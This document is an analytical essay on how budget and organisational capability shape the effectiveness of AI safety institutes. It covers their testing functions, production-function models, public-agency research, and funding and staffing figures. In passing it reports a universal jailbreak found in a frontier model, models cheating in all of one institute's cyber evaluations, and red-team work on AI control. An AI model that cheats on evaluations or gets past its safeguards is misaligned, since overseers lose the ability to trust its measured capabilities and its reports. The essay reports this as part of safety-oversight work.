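# Budget and organisational capability as determinants of how well AI safety institutes work

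## What AI safety institutes do and how their success can be judged

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and advises its government on their risks. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have since set up bodies like Britain's. Most of these institutes cannot order a company to do anything, but the EU AI Office tests models and also has a regulator's powers. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

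The AI safety institute model began in the UK. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to focus on the most advanced AI systems. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute two months later, around the time of the AI safety summit the government hosted at Bletchley Park. Japan set up its own institute in February 2024. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) treat the British, American and Japanese institutes as one type: governmental, built around technical experts, confined to the safety of advanced AI, and without regulatory powers. They count small size and light procedure among the model's strengths, along with the lack of regulatory powers, because a body that doesn't regulate gets into fewer political fights. The institutes were very new when they wrote, and only the UK's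 had published substantial work on actual evaluations. They also report that critics found the institutes too narrow, redundant beside existing standards bodies, or too close to the companies whose models they test.

The word "safety" has since dropped out of the two best-known names. In February 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech, though the minister, Peter Kyle, insisted that its work would not change. The American institute is part of NIST, the US standards institute, which reported in June 2025 that the Commerce Secretary planned to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). Since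 autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after a September executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* pointed out that the new term, for now, covers exactly the same technologies.

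### The functions

AI safety institutes mainly test models. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, described three methods that the UK institute combines. In automated benchmarks, a model answers hundreds of questions, which gives a quick measure of what it can do. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through scenarios with the model in depth. In uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, novices or computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task with the AI's help, and researchers measure whether that help improves their performance. For cyberattacks, the institute also uses simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to finish both ranges in the test, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber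 capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

The institutes also do research, because evaluations can miss things and somebody has to work out what to test for. The British institute's founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the task of pursuing questions that companies and universities were neglecting. One result is a study in *Science* in which the AI Security Institute used large-scale experiments to investigate what makes conversational AI persuasive.

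Standards work tries to spread good practice. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes the US centre's work towards AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) that run securely and work with one another. The standards the centre helps industry write are voluntary.

An AI safety institute can advise government by letter. The AI Security Institute (2026) sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter dated 29 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute told him that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day.

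Institutes share methods and run joint tests with other countries. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US centre together assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and the UK institute reported that the model trailed the leading closed American models.

Among AI safety institutes, only the EU AI Office has enforcement powers. Variengien and Martinet (2024) note in *AI Safety Institutes* that it can request information from model providers and apply sanctions. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but Araujo and colleagues explain that a company that does not follow it must prove its compliance with the AI Act by other, more burdensome means.

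Countries give their AI safety institutes different assignments, so the same work may be judged differently from one country to another. The British institute's founding document gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". NIST also lists, among the duties of the American Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), assessing adversaries' systems and defending American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. A year spent mostly on Chinese models would therefore suit the American centre's assignment but would be an odd way to pursue the British mission.

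### Outputs, use and outcomes

Effectiveness therefore means how well an institute performs the functions its government has given it. It can be judged at three levels. Outputs are what the institute produces, such as model tests and published reports. Use is what other people do with those outputs, such as when a developer fixes a flaw or a minister acts on a finding. Outcomes are the harms prevented as a result, which are very hard to observe.

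Even outputs are hard to count. Ilott and Leung gave 16 as the number of models evaluated in the first year. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* later put the figure at 22 anonymised models, with more than 62,000 harmful behaviours identified and only two detailed evaluations published. But the AI Security Institute attributed its 62,000 vulnerabilities to a single exercise with the firm Grey Swan, so the 22 may well be the number of models in that exercise rather than the institute's running total.

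The use of an institute's work is easier to see but harder to attribute. After the November letter, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put the subject at the top of the G20 agenda. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* traced his alarm to conversations with the institute and with the heads of AI companies, so the institute can claim some credit for the decision, though how much is unknown. The use of its testing software, Inspect, is easier to attribute. Ilott and Leung reported that other governments and some leading developers were using it.

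Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the UK institute "highly effective", citing the vulnerabilities it has found, the adoption of its tools, and its success in recruiting technical talent into government on lower salaries than companies pay. Finding vulnerabilities is an output, and adoption shows that the tools are used. Recruitment is closer to a means than a result. None of the three measures how much harm the institute has prevented.

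The UK institute's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 shows how much of a published evaluation outsiders can check. The institute published the model's results on the cyber ranges and disclosed that its red-teamers had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards whatever the request. The jailbreak took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Outsiders can run their own capability tests on a released model, but they must largely take the jailbreak on trust because an institute has reason to withhold a working attack. Ilott and Leung say that their results often contain sensitive material.

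OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. These updates count as use of the finding, and the order of events suggests that the finding prompted them. However, a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reported, so it is unclear whether the repair worked. The evidence therefore covers only part of the second layer, even for the testers.

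There is almost no evidence of how much harm an institute's work prevents. The ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a high score can't be converted into a number of real companies breached. The institute said its evidence could not settle how models would perform against defended systems. Estimating the harm avoided would require knowing how many attacks criminals would have run through the unpatched model, and whether another tester would have reported the same jailbreak a week later. Raw counts of attacks don't help much either. Burnham said that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, but models had become far more capable over the same period, so attacks could have risen that much however well the institute worked.

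The public learns less than this about most of the institute's work. Its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and many findings are published only in pooled form. In one such report, the AI Security Institute wrote that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another, with the two released six months apart. This is encouraging about safeguards but does not show how much of the improvement the institute caused. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, ministers credit the institute with helping developers fix flaws before systems are widely used, but outsiders cannot check that claim case by case.

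The British institute's mission suggests a more modest outcome that people can check, which is whether the government was surprised. The record is mixed, because the institute noticed a recent acceleration in AI cyber capabilities quickly but did not predict it. The institute tracks the length of cyber task, measured in human expert time, that models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and by May two new models had exceeded that trend as well.

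### Budget, capability and access

An institute's budget, meaning the money it may spend in a year, is one of two things that might explain why it does better than another. Published figures often cover something else. For example, the funding table in Araujo and colleagues' paper lists a British total running to 2030 beside an American figure for 2024/2025 and a set-up sum for the EU AI Office. The US centre gets about one-eighth as much per year as the UK institute, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

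The second is organisational capability, which consists of the skills, management, leadership and freedom to act that let an institute turn its money into results.

Skills are the most visible part of organisational capability. The US centre hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, and the UK institute hired the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving. Management covers the choice of what to test, the working procedures, and the checks on a result before anyone relies on it. These checks matter because a team with poor routines could record a model's cheating as skill. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

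Leadership means setting a direction and keeping the confidence of ministers, parliament and the companies. In September 2026 Henry de Zoete, the UK institute's director, had to explain to the chair of a Commons committee why his testers had not seen a new model. Freedom to act means being able to choose work, hire people and publish without waiting for permission. The UK institute is a directorate of a government department. In late 2024 Ilott and Leung described the government's plan to give it a basis in statute as a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. Two years later, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, it still had no legal power to make companies share their models.

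Model access, meaning a developer's permission or legal duty to let an institute test a model, should be considered separately from budget and staff because an institute can have both and still not get access. Events in September 2026 came close to demonstrating this. The UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, while Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the US, as de Zoete wrote in a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute had the same budget and staff in both cases. That month, a Cabinet Office spokesperson called it the best-funded and best-resourced in the world, in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. By October, its scientists were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon under a voluntary agreement. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test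 latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology cannot assume such arrangements are permanent.

Access to models also varies in degree. Variengien and Martinet distinguish black-box access, where testers can only send a model requests and read its replies, from white-box access, where they can examine its inner workings, and they expect the difference to affect how good an evaluation can be. This is largely not a problem for models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST reported that the US centre evaluated in April 2026. Access also depends partly on an institute's capability, since a developer has more reason to admit testers who find real flaws.

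When an institute falls short, it can be hard to tell from outside whether it needs more money or better organisation. An institute that tests too few models may be unable to pay for staff and computing power, or it may have plenty of both and use them on the wrong tests.

No study appears to measure the effect of either budget or organisational capability on the performance of AI safety institutes. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest comparative work. It scores the AI policies of seven countries and the EU, partly on whether the responsible institutions could carry them out. Prabhakar and colleagues work from official documents and state that they do not estimate enforcement success or policy outcomes. The effect would be hard to measure directly because there are only about a dozen institutes, the oldest is three years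 old, and in Britain money, staff and political attention all grew together. For now, the better evidence has to come from older regulators and public agencies, which have decades of budgets and results on record.

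## How money and capability combine to produce results

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether spending is linked to performance in older public agencies. Schools are the best-known case. In 1989 Hanushek reviewed the research on school spending and found no strong or systematic link with pupils' performance. Five years later Hedges, Laine and Greenwald examined the same question and found a positive link. Lee (2009) describes both reviews in *Impacts of Organizational Resources on Agency Performance*, a doctoral thesis on American federal agencies, and notes that researchers had reached no consensus.

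A weak average link between budget and results can mean that money does little in any organisation, or that it does a lot in well-run organisations and nothing in badly run ones. The two explanations lead to opposite decisions about an AI safety institute's budget, so it helps to specify how money and organisational capability might combine.

### Three models

Let R be an institute's results in a year, such as the number of models it tests properly. Let M be its budget and K its capability. Capability has no natural unit, so K is a score on a scale that someone has to invent.

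In the additive model, money and capability each make a separate contribution:

R = aM + bK

Here a is the number of extra results from each extra pound, and b is the number from each extra point of capability. Doubling the budget adds aM to the results, whatever K is, so a chaotic institute and a superb one would gain the same number of tests from another £10 million. Total results less than double as long as capability contributes something. Taken literally, the model is absurd at the extremes, because an institute with no money would still carry out bK tests. It is more reasonable as a description of small changes to an institute that already works, and many statistical studies assume it because addition is the simplest way to combine factors.

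In the multiplicative model, each input makes the other more productive. The usual version is the Cobb-Douglas function, named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who fitted it to American manufacturing in the 1920s:

R = A × M^α × K^β

A covers everything else that affects results, such as the quality of the available testing software. The exponents α and β measure how strongly results respond to each input. If capability stays the same and the budget rises by 1%, results rise by about α%. Doubling the budget therefore multiplies results by 2^α, so results double only if α is 1. They rise by 41% if α is 0.5 and by 23% if α is 0.3.

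The sum of the exponents α and β determines the effect of doubling both money and capability. If the sum is 1, results double too. If it is less than 1, results fall short of doubling, as one would expect of an organisation that gets harder to run as it grows. Lee cites Blau's old argument that a large staff has problems of coordination and communication that a small group does not.

Under Cobb-Douglas, doubling the budget increases every institute's testing by the same percentage, but the number of extra tests differs. With α at 0.5, an institute that tests 4 models a year would go to between 5 and 6, while one that tests 12 would go to about 17. Extra money therefore produces more tests where capability is already high. Money can also make up for poor capability. If capability halves, the institute has to multiply its budget by 2^(β/α) to keep testing the same number of models. That is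 twice the budget when the exponents are equal, and eight times when α is 0.25 and β is 0.75.

The third model is a minimum function, in which the scarcest input sets the limit:

R = min(tests the budget pays for, tests the staff can do, tests developers allow)

None of these inputs can substitute for another. A cook with flour for ten cakes and eggs for two can bake only two cakes, and more flour won't help. The scarcest input, the one that currently limits results, is called the binding constraint. Doubling the budget doubles results only if money is the binding constraint and there is enough of every other input to support twice the results. If another input runs short before that point, results rise only until they reach that limit. If the binding constraint is something other than money, doubling the budget changes nothing.

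Economists treat the three models as special cases of the constant elasticity of substitution function, which has a parameter for how easily one input can replace another. If an institute starts with equal amounts of money and capability, and the two count equally, doubling its budget raises results by 50% in the additive model, by 41% under Cobb-Douglas, and not at all under the minimum function. The models differ in how far more money can make up for a shortage of good people.

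Which function fits better probably depends on how long the institute has to adjust. If a developer refuses an institute access to a model this month, hiring somebody will not let it test that model, so the minimum function is about right over a few weeks. Over several years, the institute can train its existing staff, automate part of the testing, or shift its effort to models that anyone can download. These shortages then limit results less, and something like Cobb-Douglas becomes more plausible.

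### A worked example

In a hypothetical institute with invented figures, testing one model takes five staff a full year. The budget funds 100 posts, enough to test 20 models a year, but the institute can fill only 40 of them, enough to test 8. Developers grant it access to 12 models a year, of which it tests 8.

| Change | Posts funded | Posts it can fill | Tests the staff can do | Models it may test | Tests done |
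|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Budget doubles | 200 | 40 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Access doubles | 100 | 40 | 8 | 24 | 8 |
| Number it can hire doubles | 100 | 80 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Hiring and access both double | 100 | 80 | 16 | 24 | 16 |

Doubling the budget pays for another 100 posts that nobody fills. Doubling the number of people the institute can hire gives it 80 staff, but it has access to enough models for only 12 tests, so 20 staff have no model to test. At that point, neither more money nor more skill would produce a thirteenth test.

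Doubling access at the start doesn't increase the number of tests either, because access becomes a limit only after the institute has hired more people. A government that wins new testing rights and sees no more tests might therefore wrongly conclude that access doesn't matter. If hiring and access both double, the institute tests 16 models on its original budget. The budget becomes the limit only at 20 tests.

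The example is too harsh in one respect, because the 20 idle staff would move to the institute's other functions, some of which need less help from developers. Geoffrey Irving described such work in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), written when he left the UK institute after serving as its research director and then its chief scientist. He had arrived from Google DeepMind believing that most worthwhile safety research belonged inside the companies, but changed his mind. Research that needs full access to a model's inner workings, or training at full scale, does go most smoothly inside a company, but plenty of research needs neither. When the institute began to study AI control (ways to contain a model that may be working against its operators), no developer had such defences in place, so the researchers had one team simulate them and another attack them. Each of an institute's functions therefore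 has its own scarcest input, and a developer's refusal can stop the testing team while the research team carries on.

### When money buys capability

The example also holds the number of filled posts fixed at 40, although the number of people an institute can hire usually depends on what it offers them.

Suppose the invented institute pays staff £80,000 a year, 40 suitable people will work for that, and every extra £2,000 in salary attracts one more. Not counting computers, buildings and other purchases, its budget for 100 posts is £8 million. If the government doubles the budget to £16 million and the institute spends the increase on pay, it can offer £160,000. At that salary 80 people accept, which is enough to test 16 models, but the institute tests 12 because developers allow no more.

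Doubling the budget therefore results in either 8 or 12 tests, depending on whether the institute may set its own salaries. An outside observer would conclude that money doesn't matter if the result was 8 tests, and that it matters a great deal if the result was 12.

The institute may not need the increase. At the start it has 60 empty posts, so £4.8 million of its £8 million goes unspent. If it raised salaries to £120,000, 60 people would accept, and the pay bill would be £7.2 million. That is enough staff for 12 tests, so the institute could reach the limit on access within its original budget. It lacks permission to use its money differently, and freedom to act is part of organisational capability. To outsiders, though, it looks as if the institute has a recruitment problem that only a richer government could solve.

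Capability bought in this way gets more expensive as an institute expands. The 40 existing staff also get the pay rise, so hiring 20 more people adds £4 million to the pay bill, or £200,000 per recruit, although each earns £120,000. The first eight tests cost £400,000 each in salaries, and the next four cost £1 million each. A treasury official who used the average cost of the first eight tests to budget for more would badly underestimate the bill.

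The Cobb-Douglas formula can express the same point. Suppose that doubling the budget also multiplies capability by 2^γ, because some of the money pays for better people and systems. Doubling the budget then multiplies results by 2^(α + βγ) instead of 2^α. With α at 0.3, β at 0.7 and γ at 0.5, results rise by 57% instead of 23%.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different effects. The 23% is the effect of more money if capability stays the same, and the 57% is the total effect, including that of the capability the money pays for. A study that compares equally capable agencies will find something like the smaller figure, because it leaves out whatever money did by making them capable. A study that ignores capability may overstate the budget's effect by including the effect of skills the agency would have had anyway.

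### Why comparing budgets with results misleads

Results also affect budgets, so the simplest test, comparing a ranking of institutes by budget with a ranking by results, would mislead even with a thousand institutes.

Ministers like to fund things that work, so an institute with a string of useful findings has an easier time getting money at the next spending round. If every government rewarded good results with bigger budgets, the best institutes would be the richest even if the extra money had achieved nothing.

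Capability can grow out of success too. Irving wrote that friction with the rest of government had in many ways lessened over time, and called success at the institute "self-reinforcing" because if you turn freedom to do things differently into results, "people tend to give you further freedoms". This is one insider's impression, in a post that also invites readers to apply for the job, but the mechanism is believable. It also makes an institute's early history important. Two institutes could begin with the same money, people and rules, and one might get lucky with its first few tests. Its government would then loosen the rules, it would get more done, and the gap would widen. A researcher who compared them five years later would correctly find that the freer institute did better, but the comparison would exaggerate how much freedom the other one needed, since some of the difference began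 as luck.

Failure can also attract money. After a bank collapses or a bridge falls down, the government may decide that the agency in charge was too small and enlarge it. Large budgets then coincide with poor records, which makes money look useless or even harmful. Governments sometimes punish a failing agency with cuts instead, although Lee cites Ting's warning that politicians who do this may also reduce their own chances of getting the policy they want. A researcher who has only budgets and results therefore cannot tell whether the bias makes money look more effective than it is or less.

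This may help explain a contradiction in the research on American federal agencies. Chang (2021), in *Resource Stability and Federal Agency Performance*, cites a 2013 study by Jung in which larger budgets were associated with worse performance by federal programmes. The extra money may have done harm. Under an old theory, which Lee associates with Niskanen, officials seek bigger budgets for their own sake and can be expected to waste the increase. But programmes may also have received more money because they were in trouble.

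A further difficulty is that political support can produce both the budget and the results. A prime minister who worries about AI will probably give the institute more money, but may also press developers to give its testers access, and will read what it writes. Others then use the institute's work more as its budget grows, even if the extra money contributed nothing. The UK institute has far more money than the US centre, but it also has the prime minister's attention and a different assignment, so nobody can tell from that comparison alone how much the money contributed.

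Researchers can partly isolate the effect of resources on results by comparing agencies that performed equally well in the past, or by measuring resources a year before results. Neither method removes the influence of political support, which can last for years. Natural experiments, in which an agency's funding changes for reasons unrelated to its performance, work better but are uncommon.

### Studies that weigh money and capability together

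Boyne's *Sources of Public Service Improvement* (2003) is the usual starting point for research on public services. It sorts the things that might improve a service into five groups: resources, regulation, markets, organisation and management. According to Lee's account, resources included both money, such as spending per head or per pupil, and real resources, such as the number of teachers. Boyne treated extra resources as a determinant of performance, but did not find that an organisation's size had any systematic effect.

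Those two findings are compatible because spending per pupil measures money relative to the work to be done, while size does not. For an AI safety institute, the equivalent might be the budget per model that needs testing, which falls if developers speed up their releases and the total budget stays the same. Boyne's review is limited as evidence about AI safety institutes because it deals with services such as schools, whose staff have long known roughly what the job is, while AI testers are still working out what to test for.

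Lee and Whitford (2013) compared resources more directly in *Assessing the Effects of Organizational Resources on Public Agency Performance*, testing six kinds (administrative, human, financial, physical, political and reputational) against a core measure of how effective US federal agencies were. They drew on the resource-based view, a theory from business strategy that organisations do well when they hold resources that are valuable, scarce and hard for others to copy. Agencies did better when they had more members in their top governing body, a more professional workforce, more attention from the president and a better public reputation. They also did better with one kind of financial resource, the authority to spend "offsetting collections", which is money earned mainly through business-like dealings with the public or other parts of government. Some other resources were associated with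 worse performance.

That is weaker support for bigger budgets than it may seem. Money that an agency earns for itself is different from money that a legislature votes it, and an agency with something to sell may be unusual in other ways. Lee studied much the same question in a thesis that Whitford supervised, and did not find even this effect. Across cabinet departments and independent agencies in fiscal years 2003 to 2007, neither form of money that Lee tested, offsetting collections or ordinary appropriations from Congress, had a significant positive effect. Lee also measured each as a share of the agency's total budgetary resources. An agency with $20 million and another with $20 billion can have identical shares, so these results are almost no help in predicting what happens when a budget doubles.

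The findings about people held up better. Lee's thesis found that the same four things as in the later article helped agencies meet a larger share of their yearly targets: the number of people at the top, professional staff, presidential attention and reputation. But agencies set these targets themselves, and an agency that sets easy targets will meet more of them. Lee therefore also used the White House budget office's ratings of individual programmes, and on that measure the benefit of professional staff disappeared. The thesis also measured financial performance, and reputation was the only resource that helped on all three measures.

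Lee measured an agency's reputation by combining how many freedom-of-information requests it refused with how long it took to reply. That seems to measure how well the office runs more than what the public thinks of it. If so, the most consistent result in the thesis is that agencies that handled routine administration well also tended to do the rest of their work well. The measure of presidential attention has a similar problem. Lee counted the presidential documents that named an agency, and deliberately included concern about poor performers along with support for good ones, so success and failure could both raise the score.

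The study counted a programme as performing if the White House rated it "effective", "moderately effective" or "adequate". Programmes that had no acceptable goals, or could not collect the data to judge themselves, were rated "results not demonstrated" and counted as not performing. An AI safety institute meant to prevent harms that nobody can count would risk getting this rating, even if its testers were very good.

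Krause and Lewis (2025) argue in *Obtaining Comparable Measures of Organizational Performance* that agencies have many measures of particular tasks, but that these do not add up to a measure of how well the whole organisation performs. They try to measure how well an agency functions internally, including the quality of its management and the morale of its staff. They treat this as distinct from the agency's budget and staffing and from the results it achieves, though correlated with both. It is close to organisational capability, and roughly corresponds to K in the three models.

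*Capacity, leadership, and organizational performance* (Andrews and Boyne, 2010) tested the "black box" view of government, in which management is what happens between money going in and services coming out. After controlling for size, resources, external constraints and past performance, it found that English councils with greater managerial capacity performed better, and that leadership could strengthen the effect of good management systems.

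Controlling for past performance means that the comparison is between councils that had been doing about equally well, so the result is harder to attribute to successful councils having the time and money to organise themselves. It is still a statistical association, and something else may have improved both the management and the services. Because Andrews and Boyne also controlled for resources, their main result is that capacity matters among councils with similar resources. It leaves open whether an extra pound achieves more in a well-managed council. Their evidence that one factor strengthens another is about leadership and management systems, which are both parts of capability.

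*Local government management and performance*, a later review by Walker and Andrews of 86 empirical articles from 40 years of research, gives some idea of which parts of capability matter most. It found that staff quality, stable personnel and planning had strong positive effects. The review used support scores, which record how often tests of an idea come out in its favour. These scores show whether a finding recurs but not how large the effect is, so a small effect that appears consistently will score well.

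Of these studies, the best direct test of whether money and capability multiply is Flink and Chen's *Management Capacity, Financial Resources, and Organizational Performance* (2021), which is about roads. They used data from the transport agencies of all 50 American states between 1995 and 2013 to compare what each state spent on building and maintaining its roads with improvements in road quality. They measured capability by the grades that the Government Performance Project gave each state for managing its capital and infrastructure. The link between spending and better roads was stronger in states with high grades, whereas under the additive model it would have been the same in every state.

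Spending and management grades had a correlation of only 0.09 in this sample, so states that spent more were hardly more likely to be well managed. This makes it much easier for Flink and Chen to separate the effects of the two. It also suggests that road agencies do not automatically become better managed when they have more to spend, unlike the invented institute, which does once it can raise salaries. The grades are the weak point because they exist for only four years (1997, 2001, 2005 and 2009), and Flink and Chen applied them to the whole period on the assumption that a state's management changes slowly. A state that reorganised its transport agency in 2002 would have kept its 2001 grade until 2005.

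Flink and Chen used the same data to study sudden changes in spending. Large cuts did not significantly damage road quality, and large increases did not reliably improve it, according to American University's *SPA Researcher Shows Key to Better Roads Involves More Than Money*. This fits the idea that something other than money often limited road quality. Timing could equally explain the results, since roads wear out slowly and big projects take years, so a cut might not affect the surface until much later.

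Sometimes capability must also pass a threshold before it multiplies the effect of money. Andrews and Entwistle, in *Public-private partnerships, management capacity and public service efficiency*, studied English councils that worked with private companies. Such partnerships are supposed to bring in competition and business skills, but they also create more contracts to manage. Only councils with very strong management capacity became more efficient as a result. Under Cobb-Douglas, councils with moderate capacity should also have gained, though less. An AI safety institute that pays outside firms to do some of its testing could face the same difficulty, because somebody on its own staff has to know enough to specify the work and notice when it is bad.

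## What the institutes spend and what they have delivered

Flink and Chen could study 50 road agencies over 19 years because American states record their road spending and the condition of their roads. Much less data is available on AI safety institutes. Outsiders can work out yearly budgets only for the British, American and Canadian institutes, and the institutes do not report their results in a common form.

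### Budgets

The UK institute has the best-documented budget. Its parent until this summer was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research plans, DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million over those four years. According to a footnote, the money was to "maintain current operations".

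The institute's final budget for 2025/26 was slightly higher than the original £66 million. In a budget memorandum to Parliament, DSIT (2026) confirmed the £60 million for 2026/27 and described it as £9 million, or 13%, less than the previous year's final budget, which must therefore have been £69 million. Departments don't usually add money during the year to a body that can't spend what it has, so the increase is weak evidence that the institute could use more than its original budget. These figures are budgets, and actual spending may have differed. They also cover only research and development, so the department may have paid for offices and other support separately.

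A budget held at £60 million a year falls in real terms. If inflation is 2%, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £56.5 million buys in 2026/27, and AI specialists' pay may well rise faster than prices.

The government then changed its mind and, on 24 October 2026, a few days before the Budget, promised the institute an additional £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for this money, although it does for some other items, such as £23 million over three years for the AI Economics Institute. *Budget Bytes* (2026), published after the Budget by the technology industry's trade body, techUK, repeats the £120 million, also without a period.

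The institute's future annual budget is therefore uncertain. If the £120 million covers 2027/28 to 2029/30, the institute will have £100 million a year. If it also covers the current year, the figure is £90 million. If it all arrives in a single year, the institute will have £180 million that year and £60 million in the others. The three-year period seems most likely, because DSIT's existing plans end in 2029/30. The government does not appear to have confirmed it, so £60 million is the only firm annual figure for now.

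Press reports tend to mix up the years. Mint, for example, reported that the institute had £240 million and an annual budget of about £66 million, but the £66 million was for the year before the period covered by the £240 million. The Burnham government has announced that the institute will move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. Its accounts will soon be harder to follow, because its budget will probably no longer appear in DSIT's documents.

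The AI Security Institute has put more than £15 million into grants for outside researchers. Its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as intended, gets money from companies as well as taxpayers. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, which together with contributions from Microsoft and others brought the fund to more than £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

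The US centre gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. That is about one-eighth of a British budget of £60 million, or about $80 million at the rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million to $161 million. If the British budget rises to £100 million, the American one will be less than one-thirteenth of it. The $10 million is a ceiling, since Congress appropriated "up to" that amount for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

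The most useful figures for other countries come from a 2024 survey by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute, an average of C$10 million a year, which is less than the US centre gets because a Canadian dollar is worth less than an American one. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, which became the country's AI safety institute, received a set-up grant of S$50 million in 2022, and nobody outside seems to know how much remains. The survey described the funding of the Japanese and French bodies as unclear and left out South Korea, which had not announced enough detail.

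The EU AI Office started with €46.5 million, which the Commission moved from existing budgets. Converting that into an annual budget gives a misleading figure. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, did so in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024). It assumed the money would last five years, because the Commission had not specified a period, and arrived at €9.3 million a year. The office now has more than 140 staff, so this would come to about €66,000 each, with nothing left for computers, outside experts or anything else. The Commission presumably pays most of its officials from its general budget, in which case the €46.5 million was never meant to cover the office's running costs.

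### Staff

The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff by the end of the 2025/26 financial year, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). Its £69 million budget works out at up to £690,000 for each of them. That is far more than a tester earns, because the budget also has to pay for computing, grants, contractors, and policy and administrative staff, whose number DSIT did not give. The UK government said in December 2025 that the institute's testing team was the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world. The Associated Press called the US centre "tiny" but did not say how many people work there.

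The EU AI Office has disclosed more about its staff than about its budget, but published staff counts differ. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 were in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In late July, Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* put the unit at 36. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported a total of 71 across the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit.

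The counts of 36 and 71 are compatible, since 35 people would be left for regulation and compliance. If the safety unit has 41 people, 30 would be left. The difference is only about five people. Virkkunen may have included people whom Stan left out, such as national experts on loan or recruits who had not yet started, or a few people may have left between June and July.

The 40 or so new posts are more likely to cause confusion, because the safety unit has nearly the same number of staff. The Commission expects the posts to become available during 2027, and the two units will share them. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people in total.

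Describing Europe's enforcement staff as a 36-person team is also slightly unfair, because the regulation and compliance unit works on enforcement too and a panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office. But the panel's members don't work there full time, and the office needs its own staff who can tell them what to look for.

The table brings together what is known. A dash marks a missing figure, not a zero.

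| Institute | Annual budget | Total staff | Technical staff | Legal powers over developers | Main published outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £60m (2026/27), before any of the extra £120m | – | More than 100 (March 2026) | None | Frontier AI Trends Report; Inspect software; tests of particular models |
| US | Up to $10m (fiscal 2026) | – | – | None | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro; joint test of Kimi K3; work on standards for agents |
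| EU | – (€46.5m to set up, 2024) | More than 140 (June 2026) | Most of a safety unit of about 40 (June 2026) | Can demand documents and model access, restrict a model and impose fines (since August 2026) | Code of practice for model developers; guidelines on the AI Act |
| Canada | C$10m (average for 2024–29) | – | – | None | – |
| Singapore | – (S$50m to set up, 2022) | – | – | None | Red-teaming of a frontier model (by 2024) |
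| Japan | – | – | – | None | – |
| South Korea | – | – | – | None | – |

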